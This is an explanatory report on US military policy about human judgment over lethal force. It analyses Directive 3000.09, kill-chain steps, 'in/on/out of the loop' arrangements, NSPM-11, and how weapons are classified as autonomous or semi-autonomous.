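# Human decisions on lethal force in US military AI policy

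## The kill chain, and what "human in the loop" means

The United States armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and, in some weapons, time or guide an attack. When reporters ask who decides to kill, officials' standard answer is that a human is always in the loop. The Department of Defense's rule on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets no fixed level of judgment and does not state in general terms that a person must approve each strike.

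Officials have worded the assurance in several ways. Radha Plumb, the department's AI chief under the Biden administration, promised that "we'll always have humans involved in the decision to employ force" (Al-Sibai, *Pentagon Official Boasts That AI Is Helping The Military Kill People Faster*). In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). An official went further in a statement to CNN, claiming that the department maintains in the directive itself that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (Lyngaas 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Neither the policy section nor the glossary of the 2023 text contains such a sentence. Before the reissue, the Washington research institute CSIS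 had pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*).

So the officials are describing a practice, while the directive sets a looser requirement. A strike also involves many decisions, and "human in the loop" means something different for each.

### From finding a target to assessing the damage

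"Kill chain" is the everyday name for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The US version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) traces the list to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff. Fogleman predicted that it would soon be possible to find, fix or track, and target "anything that moves"; "engage" and "assess" were added to the list later.

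The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which also places the six steps inside a larger planning process, the joint targeting cycle. The military has since revised that publication but has not released the newer editions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes the same steps from the perspective of the air headquarters. In the invented example that follows, an enemy army keeps a missile launcher on a truck, hides it, drives it out to fire and then drives it away.

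*Find.* Before any sensor picks up the launcher, a commander has decided that launchers matter, and staff have pointed sensors at the roads and woods where one might appear. Software can then search satellite images and intercepted signals and flag anything that resembles a launcher. In a demonstration Lyngaas describes, the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the contractor Palantir, identified potential targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. People decide what to do with each detection. Under the joint doctrine, they may send it forward as a potential target, pass it to the slower process of planned targeting, keep watching it, or discard it, in some cases by entering it on the no-strike list.

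In the *fix* step, staff must confirm that the object is a launcher and establish its exact location. Software can combine readings from several sensors, compute coordinates and propose an identification. A person decides whether to pull a drone off another job for a closer look, and whether the evidence amounts to positive identification, the degree of certainty that the rules of engagement require. This step also produces an estimate of how long the launcher will stay exposed, which sets the pace for the later steps.

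*Track.* When the truck drives off, software can follow it from one sensor to the next. Staff mostly decide which sensors stay on the truck and which other task goes without them. If the sensors lose the truck in a tunnel, staff have to fix its location again, and perhaps find it again, because the next truck out may be a different one.

*Target.* In this step somebody decides to attack. Staff check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of protected and restricted sites. They estimate the harm to people nearby, match the launcher with an available weapon and present the options to whoever holds target engagement authority, the authority to order the attack. Software can rank the options and do much of the arithmetic. Bloomberg News reports that some targeting specialists would like it to do more checking as well, such as comparing a proposed target with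 public sites like Google Maps and flagging any mismatch for a person to look at. The Air Force warns that the target step can take the longest because it has so many requirements.

*Engage.* The crew or operator must receive and understand the order. They confirm that the launcher is hostile before releasing the weapon, and keep watching for anything that should change the decision. Software may choose the moment of firing and steer the missile during its last seconds of flight.

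In the *assess* step, software can compare images from before and after the strike. A person decides whether to strike again. Joint doctrine advises against recommending a second attack based on the first quick damage report, unless the weapon plainly missed.

In practice the steps run together. A single armed drone can take the launcher through all six, and according to joint doctrine, coordination and approval will then be much shorter. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of a strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. Saddam Hussein was supposedly sighted at about 2 p.m., and a bomber was rerouted at 2:48 and had left a crater by 3. The volume of targets has grown a great deal since. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said in April 2026 that Central Command had built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24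 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, presumably with many teams working in parallel.

### In, on and out of the loop

The plainest way to tell the three arrangements apart is to suppose that the person does nothing.

With a human *in* the loop, the missile stays where it is until an operator selects the launcher and fires. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects the launcher and fires on it unless the person watching steps in. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon does the same, but nobody can stop it, whether because the radio link is down, the weapon acts too fast or nobody is watching.

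The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the directive's categories: "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to human-supervised ones and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. The match is useful but rough, because the formal categories depend on who selects the target. For example, the research service counts a "fire and forget" missile as "in the loop" because an operator chooses the launcher and fires, even though the operator may be unable to call the missile back a second later.

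Being on the loop is useful only if the person has time to act. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Someone who learns of the attack on the launcher by seeing the flash cannot do that, even if they are officially the weapon's supervisor.

The phrase "in the loop" now appears in official writing. Bloomberg News reviewed a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that "a human initiates actions", and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". By the test above, that would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The revision also says that the speed of future warfare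 may require "completely autonomous systems".

These terms describe one decision at a time, and a single strike can combine several arrangements. In the launcher example, suppose software screens ten thousand images overnight and passes forty to analysts. If the launcher was in one of the other 9,960, the software rejected that image without an analyst seeing it, so people were out of the loop for that decision. For the forty, an analyst must confirm the identification before the process continues, which puts the analyst in the loop. Software then tracks the launcher while a technician loosely monitors the tracking, which puts the technician on the loop. A commander must approve the attack, so the commander is in the loop. The missile then homes in on its own, with people out of the loop for the last few seconds.

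An official who describes that strike as having a human in the loop is right about the identification and the approval, but leaves out the filter, the tracking and the homing. The filter may matter most to a village beside a real launcher that nobody noticed. A 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, acknowledges that what counts as "appropriate" human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". The official's phrase "critical operational decisions" has the same gap, because it doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

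### A weapon that selects and a tool that suggests

Two programs could recognise the launcher with the same code and still raise quite different issues. The first might run in a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds something to hit. When the program matches the launcher to its stored pattern, the drone dives into it. The second might run on a server at headquarters, where it draws a box round the launcher on an analyst's screen and ranks it third on a list of forty. Without any further human action, the first program would still destroy the launcher, while the second would only display the list.

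The first is part of an autonomous weapon system. The second is a decision-support tool, which is software that sorts information, ranks or suggests targets, or proposes actions, but fires nothing itself. Directive 3000.09 covers the first and expressly excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Public debate often blurs this distinction. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in Just Security, argues that even among weapons, people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. When a department official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", the claim concerned selecting and striking targets, as the loitering munition does, and it can be true even if software suggests every target on the list.

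A suggestion can still do harm, because the person who approves a strike usually sees only what earlier steps have supplied. In February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. When Lyngaas wrote in May, the department was still investigating, and nobody outside it could tell whether AI had played any part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker has argued that outdated information led Maven to target the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016 (reported in O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). If he is right, the error came through a tool, and human approval did not prevent the strike.

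Time pressure adds to the difficulty. At a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a fictional case involving Australian forces. A partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal officer to advise. Although fictional and not about US forces, the case is a fair test of the terms. The commander is in the loop because there is no strike unless they authorise it. The answer is less clear under the wording of the April 2026 doctrine, since the software started the process and the commander only finished it.

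### Which rules bind and which guide

Several kinds of rule bear on the human role, and they differ in force.

| Kind of rule | Who sets it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Binds the department and the president |
| Law of war | States, through treaties and custom | Binds commanders and operators in every operation |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Binds the department, within the limits of statute |
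| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Binds every part of the department |
| Joint doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Guides |
| Rules of engagement | The president, the secretary and commanders under them | Bind the forces that receive them |

According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI may be used. The statutes that the Congressional Research Service lists as mentioning Directive 3000.09 mostly require the secretary to keep Congress informed. The secretary must report any change to the directive within 30 days, and must also report any waiver issued under it.

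On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI that ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. Days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would turn the directive's policy into statute. Because a statute takes precedence over a memorandum, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer expect the amendment to effectively override NSPM-11 if it becomes law.

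The bottom two rows, joint doctrine and rules of engagement, are easy to mix up. Joint doctrine applies across the whole force. Its preface calls it "authoritative" but lets a commander depart from it if the commander judges that exceptional circumstances require it. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and within what limits forces may fight in a particular operation or theatre. They can be stricter than the law of war or the directive, but they cannot permit what the law forbids.

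The military could therefore have a firm requirement for human approval that appears in none of the public texts. The rules of engagement for one campaign might require a named commander to approve every strike, and the rules for the next might not, without any change to the directive. An official who says that a human approves every strike may be accurately describing such rules. But the military usually classifies its rules of engagement for current operations, so outsiders have little means of checking the claim and no assurance that the next rules will include the same requirement.

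## What the rules in force require of a human

### Which text is in force

The latest public version of Directive 3000.09 took effect on January 25, 2023, with the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense. NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gave the secretary 90 days from June 5, until September 3, to issue an update and ordered a review every year. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a published update.

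An unpublished update may exist. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. The first place to check the wording is the website where the department's Directives Division posts its directives. A secondhand report that the update is out is weak evidence until the text appears there. Congress should hear of a change even if it is unpublished. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary's 30-day notice to the defense committees has to describe the modification and give the reasons for it.

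The 2023 directive remains in force until the department replaces it, whether or not the deadline has passed. NSPM-11 expressly rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, but only ordered an update to the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the update would contain. He had not received a reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June.

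The organisation that will use these weapons is changing faster than Directive 3000.09. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a timetable for putting the military's scattered drone programs under a single headquarters. The department plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. The directive applies to every combatant command, so the new one would be bound by whichever version is then in force.

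NSPM-11 increased the frequency of the directive's reviews to once a year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, but the department already had to review each of its directives every ten years, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) by Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote this one under the Biden administration. Any contract, legal review or training manual that cites the directive will now need to give the date of the version cited.

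The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, so an intelligence agency outside the department could fly an armed drone without being subject to it. It also excludes several kinds of weapon, including cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and mines, although a mine can kill with nobody watching. Within those limits, it covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as lethal force.

How firmly the directive's requirement for human judgment binds is open to some argument. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the new text replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". The change probably matters less than it seems, since both Horowitz and the Congressional Research Service still say the directive requires human judgment. But the directive uses "must" for the approvals that some autonomous weapons need from senior officials, so a lawyer could argue that the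 drafters chose not to make human judgment as strict a duty.

### The standard, phrase by phrase

The central sentence of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Each phrase in that sentence is less definitive than it appears.

The phrase "designed to allow" puts the duty on the people who develop and buy the weapon. They must make human judgment possible, but the sentence does not require anyone to exercise it. Later provisions specify part of this duty. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack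 or get further input from an operator.

Under that last provision, a commander can exercise judgment by setting limits on an attack. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to hunt for missile launchers over ten square kilometres of empty desert for forty minutes. If the munition stays within the area and time limit and attacks only that type of target, its design has arguably allowed the commander to exercise judgment over the attack, even though the commander never saw the launcher it hit.

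"Commanders and operators" could mean that both must exercise judgment, or that either will do. Horowitz works through several cases that bear on this:

| Weapon | Where Horowitz finds the human judgment | What happens without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980 | A commander authorises its use; an operator switches it to automatic mode | In that mode it engages incoming threats |
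| A future air-to-air missile with AI targeting, out of radio contact | A commander authorises force; an operator launches the missile | It searches for a target and attacks it, and nobody can overrule it |
| A future uncrewed aircraft sent against enemy bombers | A commander authorises the aircraft for the mission | It identifies bombers and fires missiles at them |

Both people take part in the decision in the gun and missile cases. In the aircraft case, Horowitz mentions only the commander, who decided before the aircraft had found any bomber. So on his reading, one person's authorisation of a mission can be enough. This is a former official's view, not a formal interpretation, but his office was responsible for drafting the policy.

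"Appropriate levels" is the vaguest phrase, and deliberately so. A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and rejects any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". According to the paper, the right level can vary with the weapon, the domain of warfare, the type of warfare and the operational setting. Phalanx shows why a military would want that latitude, because the appropriate level for a single gun can change within minutes. An operator can control the gun directly against a few incoming missiles, but when more arrive than a person can track, requiring approval for each shot could lead to the loss of the ship.

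Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well without weakening anyone's accountability. Open sea and open sky are fairly clean. An autonomous tank would meet far more varied circumstances and targets, so he expects it to have a narrower mission and a large degree of human oversight. Just Security lists similar considerations: what the weapon does, how much time there is to engage, the surroundings, and how the weapon might fail. None of these considerations sets a threshold, so two competent officers could weigh them and reach different answers.

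According to the Congressional Research Service, "human judgment" means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why forces will use a weapon. It does not mean manual control of the weapon, although press reports often treat the two as the same. A pilot who fires a homing missile, for example, makes those decisions but does not control the missile's flight.

The phrase "over the use of force" does not specify whether the judgment must be about each shot, each target, the launch, the mission or the whole campaign. Officials could have written "over each engagement" but did not. In the desert munition example, a judgment about the target would require somebody to look at the launcher before the munition dives, but the order that sent the munition out may be enough for a judgment about the use of force.

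The directive still sets a minimum requirement. Horowitz, its chief drafter, explains appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, one that keeps a person accountable and the attack lawful. Because the decision must be informed, someone reviewing a proposed use can ask who made it, what that person knew about the place and the weapon at the time, and whether the weapon could later do something that the person had not foreseen. A commander who sends the munition to desert that drones have watched all morning passes this review more easily than one who sends it to a town based on last week's map. The directive's central sentence does not state these questions, but they follow from Horowitz's explanation.

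### What the people who use the weapon must do

The directive separately requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The Department of Defense's release announcing the 2023 text listed these duties directly after the design standard, which is of little use if the operator is careless.

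"Appropriate care" is as vague as "appropriate levels", but the other items refer to rules that set specific requirements. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to refrain from attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Safety rules are specific to each weapon, and rules of engagement to each operation. If the rules of engagement require a named commander to approve every strike, a person who skips that step breaches the directive as well as the orders.

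All these duties fall on people. An officer cannot pass any of them to a program, and nothing in the text supports the defence that "the system chose the target". The rules do support the department official's statement to NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

The military services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and must periodically review that training so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval. Suppose the department approved a gun for defending a ship against missiles, and a commander set it to find and attack small boats along a coast. The commander could be in breach even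 if every boat were a lawful target, because the gun was tested and approved for a different job.

The directive also includes the department's five ethical principles for AI, which the secretary of defense adopted by memorandum in February 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Horowitz's missile may conflict with this principle, because nobody can overrule it after launch. It would comply if it can break off by itself, or if "deployed systems" refers to the whole model of missile, which the military could withdraw from service after a bad shot. If the principle means that a person must be able to stop each weapon in flight, the missile would violate it. The directive does not specify which meaning applies, so the designers of such a missile would need to settle the point early with their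 lawyers.

### Testing "always in the loop" against the text

The official also gave NOTUS the June 2026 assurance about "critical operational decisions," calling it established department policy. As in the statement to CNN, the official cited Directive 3000.09 as the source of the human in the loop.

This misdescribes the directive. The phrase appears in neither the 2023 text nor the older one, and Horowitz explains that the drafters left it out on purpose because they had found that people used it inconsistently, sometimes about a weapon in combat and sometimes about the command that sends it there. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

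Officials have for years wrongly believed that the policy requires a human to authorise lethal force. CSIS's analysis of the older text cites two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, believed that policy required a person "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, thought it required a human decision before any lethal effect on another human. CSIS answered that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement.

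Nuclear weapons are the one exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also notes that the White House uses the term in nuclear policy. So when the government wanted to promise a human in the loop, it could do so in writing and specify which decisions the promise covered. The directive contains no comparable promise for conventional weapons.

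The statement might still describe what the military does now, and some evidence supports it. The April 2026 targeting doctrine that Bloomberg News reviewed describes human-initiated action as current practice. The defence company Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, but in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security also says there is no known report that the US military has authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it adds that the department has never directly denied using one.

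The word "always" is harder to defend. When a Phalanx operator switches to automatic mode, the gun selects and engages threats by itself while the operator watches, which is a human on the loop. The assurance is therefore untrue of a gun that the Navy has used for more than four decades, unless the official counts switching modes as the critical operational decision. On that reading, there is also a human in the loop for Horowitz's missile and for nearly any weapon that a person launches or turns on, so the assurance would exclude only weapons that start operating without human orders.

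The statement is best treated as a loose description of present practice. A practice can lapse without the notice Congress gets when the department changes the directive, and the April doctrine already refers to future systems in which AI starts the action.

Misreading the directive has also caused problems inside the military. Pelini, whose job was to counter drones, thought policy barred him from using autonomy that the directive permitted and even exempted from senior review. Horowitz complains that such beliefs slow the adoption of useful weapons, and he would like officials to talk about human responsibility instead of loops. He favours faster adoption and so has a reason to stress how much the directive permits, but its wording supports his reading.

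### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a stricter standard, which they call "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has used the phrase for years, and DiNapoli argues in a July 2026 article that the department should adopt it. Human Rights Watch objects that neither the 2012 text nor the 2023 text makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who will determine it.

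The United States has answered the first half of that complaint several times. In a 2016 statement that Just Security summarises, the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The 2018 white paper made the same case at greater length. Horowitz also objects to the campaigners' phrase itself, because it implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons already in service receive, let alone unguided ones. A crew has no control over an unguided bomb once it has left the aircraft.

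In an earlier paper, from March 2018, the United States argued that more human control may not be safer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the paper said that automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a given weapon, a rule that put a tired operator back in charge of the final seconds could cause deaths that the software would have avoided. However, the claim is only that automation can have these benefits, and only testing in realistic conditions could show whether a particular weapon has them.

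Much of the dispute is about what a person must control. If campaigners mean that a person must steer or supervise each munition until it hits, Horowitz is right to object, because the demand would rule out ordinary missiles that few people want to ban. But control could also mean that a person understands the weapon and sets the type of target, the area and the time. The directive's provisions on timeframe and geography come close to that. Horowitz distinguishes control over the use of force from control over an individual weapon, and recalls that a senior Air Force official once committed the service to "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Just Security considers the campaigners' phrase as ambiguous as the government's, so adopting it would not by itself settle any hard case.

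The second half of Human Rights Watch's complaint, about who decides how much human judgment is appropriate, has been answered less well. Under the directive, the services design the weapons, lawyers review them, senior officials must approve certain autonomous ones, and commanders decide how to use them. Each has some say over the appropriate level of judgment, but the policy section doesn't name anyone who must set that level for a given weapon and defend it.

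The right level of human judgment may well differ between a ship under missile attack and an infantry patrol in a city, but that variety doesn't prevent the department from setting a minimum for each. It could, for example, require a person to identify every human target before an attack. Horowitz acknowledges that it is much easier to show that a weapon can recognise enemy ships or aircraft than that it can judge whether an individual is a combatant. The directive already distinguishes between objects and people in its exemptions from senior review, which cover only autonomous weapons aimed at "materiel targets", meaning objects. But its human-judgment standard has the same wording whether the target is an object or a person.

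### What the 2026 memoranda changed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo introducing a new AI strategy for the department. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* says it was meant to speed up AI adoption across the Pentagon. The memo called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In May the department signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks.

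These accounts describe a change in pace and priorities, but none reports a change to the human-judgment standard. When the Congressional Research Service updated its primer on March 26, two months after the memo, it still gave the 2023 standard as US policy. A program manager in 2026 therefore worked under the same standard, with much stronger pressure to deliver quickly.

That pressure has the most effect on guidance that is not binding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and targeting tools. It asked an official from each project about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 department memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", and not a department instruction. Most of the teams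 had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

The office that helps to teach the guidelines is short of staff. In 2023 the department authorised it to hire ten people, but only three of those posts were filled as of February 2026, and the auditors thought the department unlikely to fill the rest. The directive's rules for weapons are binding, unlike the tenets, but they still depend on people who know what the ethical principles require of a particular design. With only three of the ten posts filled, the office can advise a limited number of projects.

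The "Accountability" section of NSPM-11 forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for seeing that "these obligations" are met. *Defining Autonomy* takes the memorandum to place accountability at every level of command, and the wording supports this, but only for those obligations. The section does not mention targets or strikes. A commander's responsibility for an attack rests on the law of war and on the directive, as it did before June 2026. The memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights, so an outsider could not sue the government for breaking it.

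The memorandum mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that America's competitors show too little regard for it, and never uses the phrase "human judgment". Under its instructions for the new directive, AI systems should respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and should fit the memorandum's general policy that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Having a person watch over an autonomous weapon could meet that definition, and perhaps so could having a person review the damage afterwards and change the settings.

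Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. He also saw an opening for Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law. His confidence may be justified, but it rests more on the military's interests than on the president's order. The department could comply with NSPM-11 whether it kept the 2023 standard word for word or dropped the words "appropriate levels of human judgment," as long as any new text respected the chain of command and kept the weapons controllable in the memorandum's sense.

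## Deciding whether a weapon counts as autonomous

Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon mainly by who selects its targets. A weapon classed as autonomous usually needs two rounds of approval from senior officials that a semi-autonomous one does not. NSPM-11 ordered an update, but there is no sign of it yet, so the 2023 definitions still apply.

### The three categories

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon malfunctions.

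A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon in its last seconds of flight, as long as the operator still decides which targets to engage.

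The directive's category of "autonomous weapon system" includes nonlethal weapons, although researchers often add "lethal" to the term when they cite this definition. A jammer that picked out enemy radars and jammed them by itself would qualify.

The categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the software is, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security considers the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has detected and attacked enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably autonomous under the US definition. CSIS claims that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", by which it means a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. Both can be right, because the directive's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets.

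### Four questions to ask in order

1. *Is it a weapon system?* The directive takes its definition of the term from the department's dictionary of military terms. It excludes unarmed platforms, with or without people on board, and any other system that is not a weapon system. A reconnaissance drone is therefore outside the directive until somebody arms it. So is software that only suggests targets, which other rules govern.
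2. *Is it one of the excluded weapons?* These are cyberspace capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance.
3. *Who selects the target?* If the weapon is meant to engage only what an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous. If it can select targets itself, it is autonomous.
4. *Can an operator intervene in time?* This matters only for a weapon that selects its own targets. If its design gives operators the means to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is operator-supervised.

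Some weapons are hard to classify even at the second question. The glossary doesn't define "mine", so a device that sits on the seabed and launches a homing torpedo at a passing submarine could arguably count as either a mine, which is exempt, or an autonomous weapon.

### Working through four weapons

Suppose a crew finds an enemy warship a hundred kilometres away, selects it and fires a homing missile. The missile is guided but nobody steers it by hand, so none of the policy's exclusions applies. It is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the ship, whether or not the crew can call the missile back.

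At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile needs nearly seven minutes to arrive, and by then a ship moving at 30 knots could be six kilometres from where the crew saw it. When the missile's seeker switches on, it has to search an area of sea that may contain other ships. The directive still counts the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected target. This is easy on an empty ocean, but in a crowded strait the crew would need to have more recent information or fire from closer range. A missile that attacked the first ship it found would be hard to call semi-autonomous.

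A ship's close-in gun, such as the Phalanx, is autonomous in automatic mode because it selects an incoming missile and fires on it without further input. The directive appears to cover such guns even though they fire unguided shells. It has a separate provision for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, which would make little sense if these guns were excluded.

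Whether the gun is also operator-supervised depends on its controls and on how quickly it can do harm. For example, it might mistake a friendly helicopter for a missile. The gun is operator-supervised if the display would let an alert sailor recognise the mistake and stop the gun before it hit the helicopter. An off switch isn't enough if the gun would finish firing before anyone could understand what was happening. The category depends on the gun's design, so a distracted sailor would not change it.

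The third weapon is a loitering munition that a commander sends to search an area for a class of vehicle, such as one model of missile launcher. The commander has chosen a place, a time limit and a type of target, but no particular launcher. Under the directive's glossary, a specific type of target is not a specific target group, so the munition selects the target and is autonomous. It is also operator-supervised if it sends back video and gives an operator enough warning to call off the dive, but not if it flies out of radio contact. The limits on area and time may help to show that the commander exercised appropriate human judgment, but they don't change the weapon's category.

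Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on what its operators had already chosen, as a recent Russian strike shows. On July 6, 2026, a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone towards the station, and its software then selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. Under the US definitions, the drone would arguably have been semi-autonomous if the operators had selected the station as the target and the software had only chosen where to hit it. If they had sent the drone there to find something to attack, it would have been autonomous. In the wreckage, investigators found a computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition, which is good evidence of what the drone could do but weaker evidence of what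 its operators had selected.

In the fourth case, the loitering munition has a software setting that makes it wait for an operator's approval. With the setting on, it works as a semi-autonomous weapon: it finds a launcher, shows it to the operator and attacks only if the operator agrees. But turning the setting off makes it autonomous again, and the directive's approval rules treat a weapon "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" as autonomous. The munition therefore counts as autonomous under those rules even if every unit leaves the setting on.

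The manufacturer could change the answer by removing the automatic mode. The answer is less clear if the code stays in the munition but is locked. Semi-autonomous weapons avoid the senior review only if they have no mode in which "they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A program office could argue that nobody intends to use the locked mode, and the directive calls for officials to document such a conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. A reviewer should find out who can unlock the mode. The claim that nobody intends to use it is hard to believe if soldiers can unlock it from a menu, and more credible if unlocking it requires new software from the manufacturer.

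### What counts as selecting a target

The Department of Defense slightly changed its definition of "target selection" in 2023. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) described it as "the determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 text describes it as "the identification" of a target for engagement. "Determination" suggests a decision, but "identification" could describe something that software does. If a munition finds a truck and an operator presses a button to approve the attack, a lawyer could argue that, under the 2023 wording, the munition selected the target by identifying it.

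The rest of the 2023 text makes that reading unlikely. It says a semi-autonomous weapon's software may identify potential targets, and it refers separately to the operator's "decision to select" them. An operator who approves a suggested target has therefore selected it, at least formally, whether or not they gave the decision any thought.

The phrase "specific target groups" is just as important, because it lets an operator select many targets without looking at each one. The 2012 directive used the phrase but didn't define it. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. This definition excludes general classes of target and specific types, such as one model of tank.

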